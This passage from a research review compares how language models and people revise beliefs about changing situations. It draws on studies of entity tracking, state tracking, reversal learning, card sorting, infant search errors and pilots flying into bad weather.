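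Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, report similar postponement after a swap. Box R holds a rabbit and box S a sock, the text swaps them, and the question asks what is in R. The Gemma and Llama models tested kept the original pairings. When asked about R, they looked up S instead and retrieved the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to pick the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The full model was right every time, so a model can track a swap without rewriting the original pairings.

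Models treat the beliefs of story characters in much the same way. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. As the model reads the story, it labels each drink with the order in which its character and container appeared. To answer the question, it looks back for the drink with the matching labels.

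To check this, the researchers copied the model's activity at the last word from one story, where the answer was "tea", into a second story, where the answer was "coffee". Copying from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the drink in the second story whose position matched that of the tea in the first. Copying from beyond layer 56 made it answer "tea". The middle layers therefore held a pointer to a place in the text, and the model retrieved the drink itself only near the last layers. When a story states that one character can see the other, the model does another lookup to add what that character saw.

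Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to work this way because they process text before it is clear what question will follow. Labelling facts for later use takes less work than answering every possible question in advance. Each experiment used 80 stories for which the model answered the question correctly, so the results describe how tracking works when it succeeds.

### Written reasoning as the missing variable

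An agent can store its state by writing down its conclusions, but the text doesn't update when the world changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied this with an agent that archives log files and must not touch locked ones. At three points in an eight-turn run, the agent receives a message that a file's lock has switched, without being told whether the file is now locked. It has to work that out from the earlier record, which stays entirely in its context.

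When Qwen3-8B acted without writing any reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. Deleting the reasoning after each turn made little difference, so the model benefited mainly from working out the state again each time rather than from rereading old conclusions. But in runs twice as long, keeping the full reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

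Old conclusions can also do harm. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments when the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then issued a new announcement that locked the file.

| What Qwen3-8B had | Times it moved the locked file, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| No notes, no new reasoning | 10 |
| Its old notes, no new reasoning | 31 |
| Its old notes and new reasoning | 21 |

New reasoning made the agent more responsive to the announcement, but 21 errors remained. In all of them, the same file's lock had also switched earlier in the run, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. The model may have mistaken the new announcement for the earlier one. In a new set of runs, numbering the announcements cut these errors from 26 to 13.

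These results support the view that a model's picture of the world is only as current as when the model last computed it. They do not support a limit on depth, because a chain of three switches is very short. A missing state is also not the whole problem, because the model did not get the same benefit when the researchers replaced its reasoning with an accurate table of every lock. When they gave it reasoning written for a slightly different history, it followed that reasoning even where its own record contradicted it.

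### Models that carry a state forward

Recurrent networks allow a more direct test. They carry a state of fixed size from word to word and update it as they read, much as the program updates its variable. If transformers hold stale beliefs because they lack such a state, recurrent networks should hold fewer.

Some recurrent models track changes better than transformers when they train on the task itself. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained small models on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. When each line named the new value, Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that can overwrite parts of its state, stayed perfectly accurate at every length. Transformers with the usual position encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. When the sequence included swaps, the transformers did not fully learn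 even the lengths they had trained on. Walker and Lyons (2026) also found in *Chess-World-Model* that recurrent models strongly outperformed a transformer of similar size at working out a chess position from the moves.

Carrying a state is not enough, though. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and similar recurrent designs have the same limit as transformers because their updates to the state are too simple. An older, slower kind of recurrent network can track the swaps with one layer. Ordinary training on text may also fail to teach a model to use its recurrent layers this way. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares two 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, a transformer and a hybrid that mixes attention with recurrent layers. Both scored only about 90% when each line named the new value, and no better than chance at every length when the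 sequence included swaps. In Mouseli and Moayedi's test, Qwen3.5-9B, another hybrid, still hit a locked file in 15.2% of its attempts when it did not reason.

The leading models show the same difference between kinds of change. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well, even in long texts, when lines named the new value. When each change depended on the current value, as in adding 5 to a number or swapping two variables, their accuracy fell to chance by the time the text reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In a version of the test about people moving between rooms, an easy line is "Alice enters the canteen" and a hard one is "Taylor moves to Bob's current location."

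### Transformers that detect a change

All of these tests announce every change, though some leave the model to work out the result. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lack of stored state need not make unannounced changes harder to detect.

In their task, the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the next output. A hidden linear rule produces the outputs, and at some point another rule replaces it. The best predictor considers every point at which the change could have happened. For each one it fits a rule to the later pairs alone, then it averages the predictions according to how probable each point is. Dudley and colleagues construct a transformer that comes as close to this predictor as desired. It works in three stages:

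1. The first layer adds up summaries of the data as the sequence goes on.
2. The second looks up the running total at each possible change point and subtracts it from the latest total, which leaves only the data since that point.
3. Two more layers weigh the possibilities and make the prediction.

The number of layers needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the sequence length, but the number of attention heads depends on what the model can learn about timing from the labels attached to each position.

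| Information about the change point | Attention heads in the construction | Trained model just after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | One for every earlier position | Large errors, then recovery over several observations |
| The interval it falls in | One for every position in the interval | The same |
| Its exact position, in advance | A fixed number | Error no higher than before it had seen any data |

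The last column comes from small transformers trained on sequences of 30 pairs. At the change, the models that were not given its position made errors almost ten times as large as those of a model starting from nothing. They then recovered about as fast as the best possible predictor with the same information. A model given the position one step late made one large error and then matched the model that had it from the start. Every change in training fell between the 10th and 20th pairs, so the models given no information could learn this interval and did as well as those that were given it.

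A transformer can therefore ignore outdated evidence when it computes an answer, without overwriting anything. It can also use old data that still help. When the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one, the trained model used the earlier pairs to predict the later ones, as the best predictor would.

The proof covers one change between two linear rules, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. The trained models also had an advantage over agents, because every sequence they were trained on contained a change. According to the fourth explanation, ordinary training lacks this evidence that a change is likely.

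### One move is a short chain

When a guard moves once and a later line gives the new location, a model needs a single lookup. Even if the text described the move as a swap, the model would have only one swap to track, and the construction above can track 64 in 32 layers. A limit on depth therefore cannot explain why a model returns to a corridor that the guard has left. In the text version of the simulated homes, transformers found nearly every moved object. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow entities through natural stories, and that large enough models are more accurate than people.

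The limit on depth matters more for agents that must follow a long series of dependent changes, such as edits to a program's variables, without writing anything down. Even on these tasks, failures may have another cause. In one of its failures on Guo and colleagues' log of moves, Claude Opus 4.8 traced the moves in writing but misread one of them. Writing out the steps had removed the limit on depth, but the model could still make a mistake at each step.

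Postponement is more relevant to a single move. If a model works out where the guard is only when something requires it, an agent busy with another part of its task may never do so. That would fit GPT-4o's falls on the frozen lake, since it could identify its outdated notes when asked. However, choosing the next square should prompt a model to work out whether that square is safe, and similar notes hardly misled Qwen3.6-Plus.

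Researchers could test this by stopping an agent before each move and asking where the guard is, without adding any information. If the question alone made it choose a safe route, the agent already had the evidence and the ability to use it, and needed only a prompt to do so. If it named the right corridor and still walked into the guard, it would have failed to act on a correct belief.

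## People and models on the same changing tasks

So far this report has compared models with an ideal agent, but people fall short of that standard too. Giving people and models the same task shows whether slow revision is peculiar to models, but few studies do this in a world that changes. People far outscored the models on pictures in the simulated homes, but nothing moved while people explored. The reversed pattern of interference came from comparing separate experiments. Closer comparisons use two tasks from psychology: reversal learning, in which the better of two options becomes the worse one without warning, and sorting cards by a rule that changes.

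### Choosing between two planets

In the reversal-learning study discussed under the fourth explanation, Wang and colleagues had three models choose between two planets, E and V, 250 times. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. The chance of winning depended on which of three hidden states the game was in. In the first, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. In the second, both won 50% of the time. In the third, E won 20% of the time and V 80%.

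The state changed once the player had picked the better planet in 7 of the last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if that never happened. On the fixed schedule, the three states always came in the same order. On the random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs on each schedule.

The instructions warned about changes and said that even the better planet sometimes lost. Before every choice, the model saw a list of all its earlier choices and their outcomes. It had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing.

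| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Regret after a change (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reference data | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
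| DeepSeek V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |

Perseveration here is how many trials in a row the player keeps choosing the old favourite after a change. Regret is the total cost of choosing the worse planet, at 60 coins each time, over the next 20 trials or until the state changes again.

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, but they reacted to losses much less than people did. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly reacted at all. Wang and colleagues took the human figures from an existing dataset, so part of the gap may come from differences between the task given to people and the one given to the models.

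Switching after every loss would also be a mistake. Suppose that the state changes on about one trial in ten and that one planet is better at any given time. Under the limit on confidence that Glaze and colleagues derived, a player's odds of being on the better planet should never exceed 9 to 1. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so a single loss cuts those odds to 2.25 to 1, and the player should stay. A second loss in a row makes the odds about 2 to 1 against the planet, and the player should switch. A good player therefore stays after many single losses. People switch after half of all losses, which may well be too often.

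People do take the noise into account. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a version of the task without noise, where the right choice is always rewarded and the wrong one never is, so the first missing reward means that the options have reversed. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices, and macaques after 71%.

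### Rigid play that still pays

On the random schedule, Gemini 3 Flash persevered with the old planet more than three times as long as people did, yet it won almost as often and had less regret. A player can make up for leaving the old planet late by staying on the new one. People left the old planet after about three trials, but their regret was equivalent to six trials on the worse planet, presumably because they kept leaving the better one after chance losses.

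But the number of wins is a weak measure of skill in this game. The two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so a player who guesses wins 125 times on average. If the people in the dataset played equally long games with the same odds, they won only 12 more times than a guesser would. This is partly because the state changes sooner for a player who is doing well. A player who never left the first planet would win about 110 times, because its good stretches would end after 7 to 10 trials and its bad ones would last 16. DeepSeek won even less often on the fixed schedule, 84 times, so it must have changed planets at bad moments.

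On the random schedule, the regret figures make the models look better than they are. After a state that favours E, the schedule moves to the 50/50 state half of the time, and from there it returns to favouring E half of the time. So in a quarter of cases E is favoured again after the 50/50 state, and a player who stays with E is right. The study's formulas still count this as perseveration, even though the player has no regret.

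If regret after real reversals were the same on both schedules and the other quarter added none, average regret would fall from 403 coins on the fixed schedule to 302 on the random one for Gemini, and from 459 to 344 for GPT-5.2. The measured averages on the random schedule are 317 and 369. Wang and colleagues read the longer perseveration on the random schedule as a sign that models commit more firmly when the world is unpredictable, but their counting method could produce much of the same pattern. On the fixed schedule, where the favourite always alternates, both models had more regret and fewer wins than people.

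DeepSeek's perseveration averages of 20 and 27 trials also need careful interpretation. They are longer than any state can last, so the count must include trials from later states, and in some of those the old planet was the better choice again.

### Separate learning rates for wins and losses

To find out why the models stayed, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the choices. Each planet has a value that starts at 0. After each trial, the value of the chosen planet changes by

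learning rate × (outcome − old value)

where the outcome is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Wins and losses have separate learning rates. The values then determine the next choice:

chance of choosing E = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of E − value of V)))

A player with a high β nearly always picks the planet with the higher value, and one with a low β chooses more randomly.

The table gives the fitted numbers, with the models on the random schedule. The last column works out an example in which the player's current planet has a value of 0.8 and the other has 0.

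| Player | Learning rate, wins | Learning rate, losses | β | Losses in a row before the other planet has the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 8.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 7.0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 20 |

DeepSeek stays because losses barely change the values it assigns to the planets. Gemini learns from losses as fast as from wins, but it strongly favors the planet with the higher value even when the difference is small. When one planet's value is 0.5 higher, Gemini picks it 99% of the time and people pick it 66% of the time. After one loss in the example, the value of Gemini's planet is still 0.33 higher, so Gemini would stay with 94% probability.

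These numbers describe the player's choices and may not correspond to anything inside the player. Wang and colleagues warn that a very high learning rate may reflect something the formula leaves out, such as the player noticing that the state has changed. The human β is also imprecise, estimated at 1.3 with an uncertainty of 0.9.

In a second version of the formula, a win for one planet also lowers the value of the other, and a loss raises it, by a fraction κ of the usual amount. Under this version, Gemini no longer learns evenly from wins and losses, with learning rates of 0.38 for wins and 0.15 for losses. The fraction κ is 0.71 for Gemini and 0.82 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.40 for people.

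A high κ favours the old choice only when the learning rate is higher for wins than for losses, as it is here. Wang and colleagues argue that a high κ makes a player rigid because every win further lowers the value of the rejected planet. But every loss raises that value again, which should help the player switch.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found, like Wang and colleagues, that models gave old outcomes more weight than people did. On their card-gambling task, all five models had higher learning rates than people. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, mostly because the two studies define the learning rate differently. A high rate means relying more on the accumulated past in Li and colleagues' formula, but more on the latest outcome in Wang and colleagues' formula. Li and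 colleagues also found that the models picked the option with the higher estimated value more consistently than people did.

### Surprises and abandoned goals

People sometimes switch away from an option that has just done well. In a task from *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), one option usually lost 1 point and on rare occasions won 10. People were more likely to leave this option on the trial after a 10-point win than on the trial after the usual loss. None of the models did this; they followed whichever option had just done better. A habit of reconsidering after any surprise could help a person notice that the world has changed, even though leaving a winning option looks irrational.

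Training a model on human choices does not reliably give it human flexibility. Centaur is a Llama model trained on the choices people made in psychology experiments, including a reversal task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a game with a single reversal and no noise. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had stopped giving rewards, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

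However, people do not always abandon a goal sooner than models do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players collect animals to fill fishing nets and can abandon one net for another when the offers change. People are known to stay with their current goal in this game long after a better one is available. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B stayed about as long as people did. GPT-5 stayed longer and filled fewer nets, although it was as good as people at picking the best alternative once it switched. The other models' persistence ranged from very low to very high.

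### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from the 1940s. Each card shows one to four symbols of one shape and colour. The player matches it to one of four other cards and learns only whether the match was right. The hidden rule is to match by one of colour, shape or number. The rule changes without notice, usually after a run of correct answers.

Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, worked out how well a competent player must do. If the rule changes after n correct answers in a row and there are t possible rules, the player needs at most t − 1 wrong answers to find the new one. The share of correct answers is then at least

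n / (n + t − 1)

which is 75% for their version, with six correct answers and three rules. GPT-4 scored 82% while answering with only a number. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 28.5% and Llama 70B 32%, though both got more than 90% right when the rule never changed.

Gemini's average score of 28.5% is close to what two different strategies would produce. Guessing among four cards would average 25%. Learning the first rule and never abandoning it would get about six of the 25 cards right, or 24%. The average alone cannot show which strategy Gemini's play resembled.

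Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, varied both the input and the prompt. Three models and 30 people each sorted 64 cards, and the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The table shows how many such runs the models completed on average, compared with 4.7 for people, who saw pictures.

| Input and prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
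|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with a chain of thought | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Pictures, with a chain of thought | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Text, answer only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pictures, answer only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With text and a chain of thought, the models also made about as many perseverative errors as people did, between 6.3 and 7.6 compared with 6.9 for people. About four of these errors are nearly unavoidable, because a player's first answer after each silent rule change naturally follows the old rule. The results were similar when the researchers disguised the test as a task about alien planetary systems, so the models were probably not relying on having read about the original test.

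Without a chain of thought, the models failed almost completely, but often not because they kept using an old rule. When Gemini was shown pictures and asked only for an answer, it made fewer than two perseverative errors and 40 errors of other kinds. It rarely found a rule that it could have kept using.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, reached a much less favourable result. Six open-weight models sorted 102 cards described in text, and each rule lasted 10 to 15 cards however well the model was doing. The models were right 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for people in older studies. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule. These errors did not become rarer the longer the new rule had been in force, and accuracy fell as the test went on. Larger models did not do consistently better.

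De Langis and colleagues ruled out written reasoning because people taking the test have to answer fast. This makes the conditions more alike in one respect, but people still have about a second to work out the rule before they answer, while a model that answers at once must work it out in a single pass through its layers. Combined with Hao and colleagues' results, this suggests that the two studies disagree mostly because only one allowed written reasoning. The models also differ, and a capable model can sometimes manage without written reasoning, as GPT-4 did with 82%. Kennedy and Nowak's prompt helped by spelling out the strategy of changing rules after an error and keeping a rule that works, but Gemini and Llama failed with the same prompt.

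### Newer models and clearer perseveration

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested 10 reasoning models and 11 people. They also tested people on a version of the task that showed the full record of past cards and feedback, which models always have in their context. This raised people's average score only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84, because the record does not include the current rule.

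The rule changes after five correct answers in a row. For each rule, a player scores 5 divided by the number of cards needed, or 0 if the rule is unfinished. A player who finds every rule after one wrong answer each time scores 0.83. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule.

| Player | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, record visible | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
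| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The best models match people in every column. Each model ran each version only three times, so small differences mean little, but the collapses are too large to be due to chance.

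The low scores have different causes. Grok 4.1 Fast needed 6 cards to complete the first rule in the easy text version and 38 with pictures. It struggled before any rule had changed, which points to poor perception, as in the simulated homes. On the hard text version, GLM-4.5V completed its first rule as fast as GPT-5 and never drifted from a rule it had found. But after the changes, 68% of its choices followed a rule that the feedback had already excluded. This is perseveration in the strict sense, even though the model could reason before every answer.

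Qwen3-VL-235B also returned to excluded rules, in 73% of its choices on the easy text version. But like Qwen3.5-9B on BeliefTrack, it was not simply rigid, because it also abandoned correct rules. It made errors on 77% of the cards that followed three correct answers in a row.

Agents can try several things at once, which card players cannot do. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools and silently changed which group worked. No people took this test. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns even though it sent only a quarter of its calls to that group, because it usually called the other groups alongside the right one. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to commit to one group. It sent 40% of its calls to the new group on average but completed only 66% of its turns.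 An agent that calls every group doesn't have to decide which one works, but it makes many useless calls, and this approach would be risky with tools that send messages or delete files.

### Gathering evidence and drawing the conclusion

Reversal learning and card sorting mix two skills, since each choice both tests an idea and earns the reward. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these skills in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others do so 50% of the time; otherwise they light up green. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three unavailable in any round, then names the biased button and is scored only on that answer.

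All four buttons start with a probability of 25%. If the player presses A and sees red, A's probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. If the player sees green, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 6%. The best strategy is to keep pressing the most likely available button and then name the most likely one. It succeeds in only 67.8% of games because short games often provide too little evidence.

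To measure how much a player loses by gathering poor evidence, the researchers work out the best possible final answer from the player's own presses and compare its success rate with 67.8%. Any further loss comes from drawing the wrong conclusion. Forty-six people played 100 games each. The model figures are averages for eight models set to reason at length.

| Player | Lost by gathering poor evidence | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
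|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning models | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and the best models both succeeded in about 61% of games. People chose nearly the right buttons to press but misjudged what they saw, while the models drew good conclusions from less useful evidence. More reasoning reduced the models' loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points, but their loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. Every model, at every reasoning setting, chose its presses less well than people did.

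The result for models agrees with AdaExploreBench, where models used good evidence well but chose poor tests. For people, some of the 5.8 points may come from forgetting, if they had to remember up to 15 colours while the models could read them in the context.

The researchers choose the biased button at the start of each game and keep it, so the hidden state doesn't change during play. Players have to revise their guesses as evidence accumulates, but they never have to consider whether old evidence is out of date, and the game doesn't reward them for rechecking a settled fact.

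In one game, GPT-OSS-20B failed to revise an early guess at low reasoning effort. Around the eleventh round, the evidence shifted from favouring button C to favouring A. Guiomar and colleagues gave the model the same sequence of evidence at low and high effort, and compared its internal activity with its typical activity when choosing each button. At high effort, the activity moved away from C in round 12 and settled on A by round 14. At low effort, it stayed closest to C until the end.

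## Why people fail to revise, and whether the causes are the same

People and models can both keep an old choice for too long, but the causes may differ. A person may do so because they forget, get tired or hate starting again, whereas a model doesn't get tired and can reread its whole context. Psychologists have studied the human failures for decades and still disagree about what causes several of them.

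### Infants who search in the old place

In the A-not-B task, devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an experimenter hides a toy at place A several times and lets an infant find it. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, so the change is not silent. Infants between 8 and 12 months old often still reach for A. Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026), in *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, report that the error becomes rarer with age and more common when the infant has to wait before searching.

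*Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* (Dunn and Bremner, 2019) reports that infants as young as eight months look longer when somebody retrieves a toy from the wrong place, which suggests that they know where it should be. Piaget, by contrast, thought that infants of this age only partly understood that hidden objects continue to exist.

The psychologist Adele Diamond instead blames weak memory and immature inhibition. The infant has to remember B during the wait and hold back a reach that has just worked several times. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* recounts that when Diamond cut the wait to two or three seconds, infants who had made the error stopped making it.

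Infants also make the error when the toy is in full view at B, so poor memory cannot be the whole cause. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* reports that they make it even when there is no hidden object to find. It attributes the error to immature control of reaching, with each reach towards A making the next one more likely.

Another explanation is that the experimenter misleads the infant. Dunn and Bremner describe a 2008 experiment by Topál and colleagues in which 81% of infants made the error when the experimenter smiled, spoke to them and made eye contact. The rate fell to 48% when the experimenter faced away and to 41% when the experimenter was out of sight. Topál and colleagues concluded that infants take friendly signals as a lesson that toys belong at A. But both lower rates are close to the 50% expected if infants searched two hiding places at random, so the unusual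 situation may have distracted them instead.

Dunn and Bremner made a smaller change with 48 nine-month-olds, varying only where the experimenter looked. Few infants searched at A when the experimenter looked at B, and infants kept searching at A for longer when the experimenter looked there. Infants evidently use an adult's gaze, but this does not rule out weak inhibition, since a glance at B could also help an infant resist reaching to A again.

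### Adults who move one object rather than another

Suppose a person believes that a lamp, a vase and a clock stand in that order from left to right, then learns that the clock is to the left of the lamp. Moving either the clock to the left end or the lamp to the right end would resolve the conflict. In such tasks, people move the clock about 80% to 90% of the time.

*Grounded Spatial Belief Revision* (Nejasmic, Bucher and Knauff, 2013) attributes such preferences to the different roles of the two objects in the sentence. The sentence gives the clock's position relative to the lamp, so people treat the lamp as fixed and the clock as movable. If the sentence described the same arrangement by saying that the lamp is to the right of the clock, people should prefer to move the lamp.

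People do revise their beliefs here, but they choose which one to give up based on the wording. That could mislead them if the lamp were on wheels and the clock were fixed to the wall. The task also involves revision in Katsuno and Mendelzon's narrow sense, because nobody has moved anything.

### Too little attention to how often things change

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested whether people adjust to how changeable their surroundings are. A computer drew from a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw it could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each of ten balls, 40 people estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The chance of a switch and the contents of both bins stayed on the screen throughout.

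Let p be a person's estimate so far, q the chance of a switch before each draw, and d the number of times likelier a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one. After a blue ball,

odds that the switch has happened = d × (p + (1 − p)q) / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

Every series starts with the red bin, so p is 0 before the first draw. If the first ball is blue, the correct probability of a switch depends heavily on the setting:

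| Chance of a switch before each draw | Bins 60% one colour (d = 1.5) | Bins 90% one colour (d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |

People adjusted to these differences, but not enough. In the most changeable setting with the clearest signals, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23.1 percentage points, but it raised them by only 11.6. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, it should have raised them by 5.6 points, but it raised them by only 2.2.

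Massey and Wu conclude that people are most likely to under-react in changeable settings with clear signals and to over-react in stable settings with noisy ones. In this experiment, though, the over-reaction was mostly relative, since people revised too little after blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. They even made a slightly smaller share of the correct revision in the stable, noisy setting (39%) than in the changeable, clear one (50%).

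Better support comes from a formula that Massey and Wu fitted to all the estimates. It has the same form as the correct calculation but lets q and d differ from their true values. Multiplying out the fitted numbers gives the chance of a switch that people seemed to assume:

| True chance of a switch | Chance that best fits people's estimates |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 10.0% |

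The true chance rises tenfold from the first row to the last, but the fitted chance rises only threefold. People also treated the signals as more alike than they were. A ball from the clearest bins should have multiplied the odds by 9, but people responded as if it multiplied them by 5.6. For the noisiest bins, the correct multiplier was 1.5 and people responded as if it were 2.1.

Massey and Wu call this system neglect. In their view, people pay more attention to the latest ball than to the process that produced it. Forgetting can't explain the result, since the numbers stayed on the screen throughout. Feedback at the end of each series helped mainly during the first quarter of the session. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that experience improved average performance but made almost no difference in some of their 12 settings.

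### Learning faster when rewards are volatile

People look much better at judging change when they learn about it from experience. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the people had the volatile phase first.

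Behrens and colleagues found that people's learning rate was higher in the volatile phase. In both phases, their average rate was within one standard error of that of an ideal learner that estimates both the odds and how quickly they change. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* also reports average learning rates that rose with volatility, from 0.39 with none to 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high.

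Slow revision after a long stable period is not always a fault, because even the ideal learner revises slowly then. After 120 stable trials and another 15 in which the chance of blue had fallen to 20%, it still assigned a substantial probability to nothing having changed. After 25 more trials it was confident of the new odds, but it still rated another change as more likely than it had before the shift.

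Later work complicates this account. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* varied volatility and noise separately. Volatility raised people's learning rates, as it should. But when volatility was low, noise raised them too, although noisy outcomes should get less weight. People seem to have mistaken some of the noise for change. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes the evidence on volatility as mixed, because some studies have found lower learning rates in more volatile settings.

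These results contradict Massey and Wu's less directly than they seem to. Behrens and colleagues let people experience two phases at length, while Massey and Wu gave participants the numbers for 12 settings and only ten balls at a time. People may be able to learn a rate of change from experience but struggle to use one they read on a screen.

### Pilots who fly on

The closest human parallel to a moved threat is plan continuation error in aviation. *The Psychological Mechanisms of Pilots' Plan Continuation Errors* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for keeping to a flight plan despite growing evidence that it has become unsafe.

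In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) put 32 pilots, many of them students, in a flight simulator. None was qualified to fly by instruments alone, so they needed to see where they were going. About 45 minutes into a one-hour flight, visibility fell from five miles to two, below the legal minimum for such pilots. They had five minutes to turn away, but 22 flew on.

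The pilots who flew on overestimated the visibility by 1.4 miles on average, while those who turned away estimated it correctly on average. Visibility estimates predicted the decision better than anything else Wiegmann and Goh measured. The pilots who flew on also rated their own skill higher, though the two groups had similar experience. Many of them may have failed to notice how bad the weather had become, rather than noticing and flying on anyway. But they gave their estimates after the simulator had stopped, so some may have remembered the weather as better than it was because they had flown into it.

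An alternative explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of the time and effort they have already spent. It may matter in some flights, but the evidence is mixed. If it were the main cause, pilots should be most reluctant to turn back late in a flight. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, found that pilots who met bad weather early flew on for longer before turning away than those who met it late, and judged the weather more optimistically. Another simulation found pilots readier to continue after flying further, but only in one type of scenario.

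Being close to finishing a task may separately make people reluctant to leave it. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, describes an experiment in which people fighting a simulated fire had to decide whether to leave it for a more urgent one. They were more likely to stay if they had nearly put out the first fire, but less so on later attempts. The review is unclear about stress, since Singh writes in one place that time pressure greatly increased this reluctance to switch and in another that time pressure alone did not.

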